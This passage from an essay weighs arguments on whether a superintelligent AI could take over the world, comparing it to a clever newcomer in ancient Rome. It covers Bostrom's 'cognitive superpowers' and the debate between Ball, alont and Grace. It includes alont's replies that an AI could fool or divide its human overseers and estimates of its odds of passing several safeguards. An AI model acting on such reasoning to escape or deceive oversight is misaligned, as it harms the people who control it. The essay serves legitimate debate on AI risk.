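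titotal, who is a computational physicist as well as the amateur in the Stockfish experiment, answers that most of those bits repeat each other. After 20 frames of a falling apple, the next frame adds almost nothing. A video of two apples would even seem to count against Newton's theory that masses attract each other, because they fall side by side without moving together. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. To measure a force that small, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment with very heavy balls and shield it from every draught.

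titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites them to think about how an AI could deduce general relativity from these. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made without either Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than Ball makes it sound. Ball writes that the AI would "infer" relativity, whereas Yudkowsky says only that it would consider the theory, perhaps as less likely than Newton's. But having the right theory on a long list of possibilities isn't much use until an experiment distinguishes it from the others. The humans in Yudkowsky's story don't succeed by theorizing alone either. They learn much of what they need from the aliens' research papers and have to get an alien to do some physical work for them.

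Yudkowsky is right that people waste evidence. Everyone in ancient Greece had seen things fall, yet most scholars believed Aristotle's account of falling for well over a thousand years. Aristotle's pupil might correct many such errors by thinking harder about what everyone could already see, but would do much worse where the evidence was hidden or took years to appear, as it was for the men eating nardoo.

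### What an AI has that Aristotle's pupil lacks

The blogger alont, in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, agrees with Ball about the baby but considers it a bad analogy for AI. In alont's alternative, an alien mind far more intelligent than any human wakes up in a data centre with much of humanity's knowledge. While the rest of the world stands still, the mind makes thousands of copies of itself and keeps improving the ones that do best. Ten thousand copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, do 100,000 days of thinking in a day, or about 274 years. alont considers this a cautious estimate. The AI 2027 scenario has 200,000 copies running at 30 times human speed, which would be more than 16,000 years of thinking a day.

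These figures apply to work that the copies can divide among themselves, and each of the 10,000 copies has thought for the equivalent of only ten days. If just 1 per cent of a problem consists of steps that must be taken one after another, 10,000 copies will solve it about 100 times as fast as one copy would, which is still a huge advantage.

Starting with humanity's records may matter even more. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at using them. But she points out that people also learn a lot by picking up habits, working beside others, or using things like factories that contain the work of their builders. Ball gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Some of its knowledge is secret by law, and some is spread across the company, so that no single employee knows it all. Similarly, the explorers at Cooper's Creek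 couldn't have looked up the safe way to prepare nardoo, though it was common knowledge there.

How many of an AI's advantages would be useful in Rome? Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers", tasks at which an AI might vastly outperform people.

| Superpower | What it covers | Use in Rome around AD 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Almost none, since the newcomer can't redesign or copy a brain |
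| Strategising | Planning for distant goals against intelligent opponents | Great |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Great, but only with a few people at a time |
| Hacking | Breaking into computer systems | None |
| Technology research | Designing new inventions | Some, within the limits of Roman infrastructure |
| Economic productivity | Earning money through mental work | Considerable, though a foreigner has few legal protections |

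Romans already practised the three most useful of Bostrom's six superpowers: strategy, social manipulation and making money. Octavian was a skilled strategist, Alexander of Abonoteichus manipulated his followers, and plenty of freedmen grew rich, so the newcomer would be competing with experts. Bostrom thought that an AI with another of the superpowers, intelligence amplification, could use it to acquire the other five. An agent with a human brain can't do this, so Rome is a poor test of what might be the most important ability.

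### Thinking and waiting

Mathematics is the clearest example of work that needs only thought. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that AI models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that debate and notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to about 880,000 hours, or 100 years, of continuous work.

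The agents relied on mathematics that people had already developed, though they didn't need a laboratory and a computer could check every step of the proof. The extent of that reliance is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Alexander was replying to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment reveal. Alexander answers that each generation of AI models has been more intelligent than the last, and that we have no good reason to expect this to stop at the human level. He is right, but a proof about fluids does little to answer Pinker's point about experiments, because nobody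 had to observe anything to find the proof.

Ball makes the same point as Pinker using the example of a dry planet that is about to get rain. He asks where exactly its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years, and argues that no intelligence could find out faster than by waiting. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that some processes have no shortcut that gives the result sooner than the process itself. One of Ball's readers replied that nobody needs such exact foresight to take power. Someone founding a town on Ball's planet would need to know only which valleys were likely to flood, and a good geologist could predict that.

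Experiments are a more serious limit. Suppose a research project takes ten years, four spent thinking and six waiting for results. Thinking a thousand times as fast would reduce it to just over six years. A better mind could also choose better experiments, and if it needed only half as many, the project would take about three years. Ball wants automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments at once, which would help when the experiments don't depend on each other's results.

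### Ball's four obstacles

Ball concludes that a superintelligent AI would fail to take over the world even if it wanted to and nobody had installed safeguards. He names four obstacles, all of which the newcomer in Rome would also face. He doesn't think any one of them would be enough to stop the AI, so he relies on their combination. alont answers each in turn.

| Obstacle | Ball's argument | alont's reply | In Rome |
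|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | A takeover involves many steps that cost money | Much weaker AI systems have already acquired money and computing power by themselves | A year's allowance at most |
| Unpredictable systems | Even a superintelligence can't reliably predict economies or societies | It only has to cope with them better than people do | Plagues, storms and the moods of emperors |
| Hidden knowledge | No one can deduce secrets from first principles | People have always leaked and stolen secrets | Plots at court and informers' letters |
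| Human oversight | Too many systems and procedures have people checking them | People may not know what they are dealing with, and can be fooled or divided | Governors, guards and the emperor |

alont is most convincing about the first two. An AI that does valuable work can probably find money, and a general who predicts battles slightly better than his enemy doesn't need to predict them perfectly.

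Hidden knowledge is harder to acquire. alont points out that at least eight Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. But the Soviet Union didn't test its own bomb until 1949, four years after the Americans, because it first had to build the reactors and factories and its people had to learn to run them. Stolen documents help their readers avoid many mistakes, but they don't give them the skill of the people who wrote them.

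alont compares an AI under human oversight to a prisoner cleverer than all the guards and everyone who designed the prison. Clever prisoners mostly stay in prison, though, because walls hold them as well as they hold anyone else. The comparison is more worrying when the guards want something from the prisoner. People build AI systems to use their advice and work, so they can't simply isolate the systems. Tiberius had the same problem with Sejanus, who was useful to him for years before becoming a threat.

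Whether Ball is right that the obstacles are much stronger together depends partly on an AI's chance of getting past each one. If the four were independent, an AI with a 50 per cent chance at each would get past them all about 6 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance at each, it would succeed about 66 per cent of the time. The obstacles aren't independent, though, because money buys knowledge and knowledge helps to win people over, just as Hobbes said that power leads to more power. An AI might also get more than one try. At 6 per cent a time, 20 separate attempts would give it about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, provided that people learned nothing from the failures.

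The same reader of Ball's essay suggested a better way to frame the disagreement. An AI that couldn't do every job the economy depends on, including making the machines that make chips, probably wouldn't take over, because it couldn't keep itself running afterwards. But humans do all these jobs with human intelligence, and predicting the course of a river isn't one of them. Ball therefore has to explain which of these jobs an AI will never be able to do.

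By October 2026 Ball was OpenAI's head of strategic futures and expected security incidents involving AI to get worse and faster, but he still saw some support for his view in how little had changed. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that if people who expect AI to displace humans had been told about today's systems five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human control than we see. This is fair evidence that intelligence isn't the only limit on how fast AI changes the world. It is weaker evidence about takeover, since most of these systems are doing what people ask.

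### Grace's doubts about overwhelming power

Grace separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that someone with more control than a rival tends to gain even more. The second is that someone with more intelligence will end up with more control even if the rival starts with more of everything else. The argument for AI takeover depends on the second claim, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe it. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and an AI might have none of them. People can refuse it legal rights or a place in politics. Its earnings may go to its owner, as a Roman slave's earnings did by law.

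She also doesn't see intelligence overwhelming other advantages among people. By her rough figures, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average intelligence. She notes that MENSA, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world."

Scott Alexander responded to such evidence by saying that humans are all nearly the same in intelligence, but Grace doubts this. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while a player who moves at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points below an amateur. The human range is therefore a large part of the whole scale, and computers took about four decades to cross it, from amateur play in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. Recent progress has weakened her argument in one respect, because AI went from counting trophies to the Navier–Stokes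 proof in about four years. This speed affects how soon a much larger gap in intelligence will appear, but Grace also questions how much power such a gap would bring.

Grace thinks the total amount of thinking may matter more than how clever any one mind is. AI systems that were together slightly more capable than John von Neumann, a brilliant twentieth-century mathematician, probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Partly for this reason, she still considers the risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could be almost certain of disaster.

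Von Neumann worked on the Manhattan Project, and Grace notes that his arrival didn't make it quick. It took about 100,000 people several years, and most of them poured concrete, laid pipes and ran machines in Tennessee and Washington State. By alont's figures, 10,000 copies of an AI would do as much thinking as 100,000 people, but they could replace the whole workforce only if all its work were thinking.
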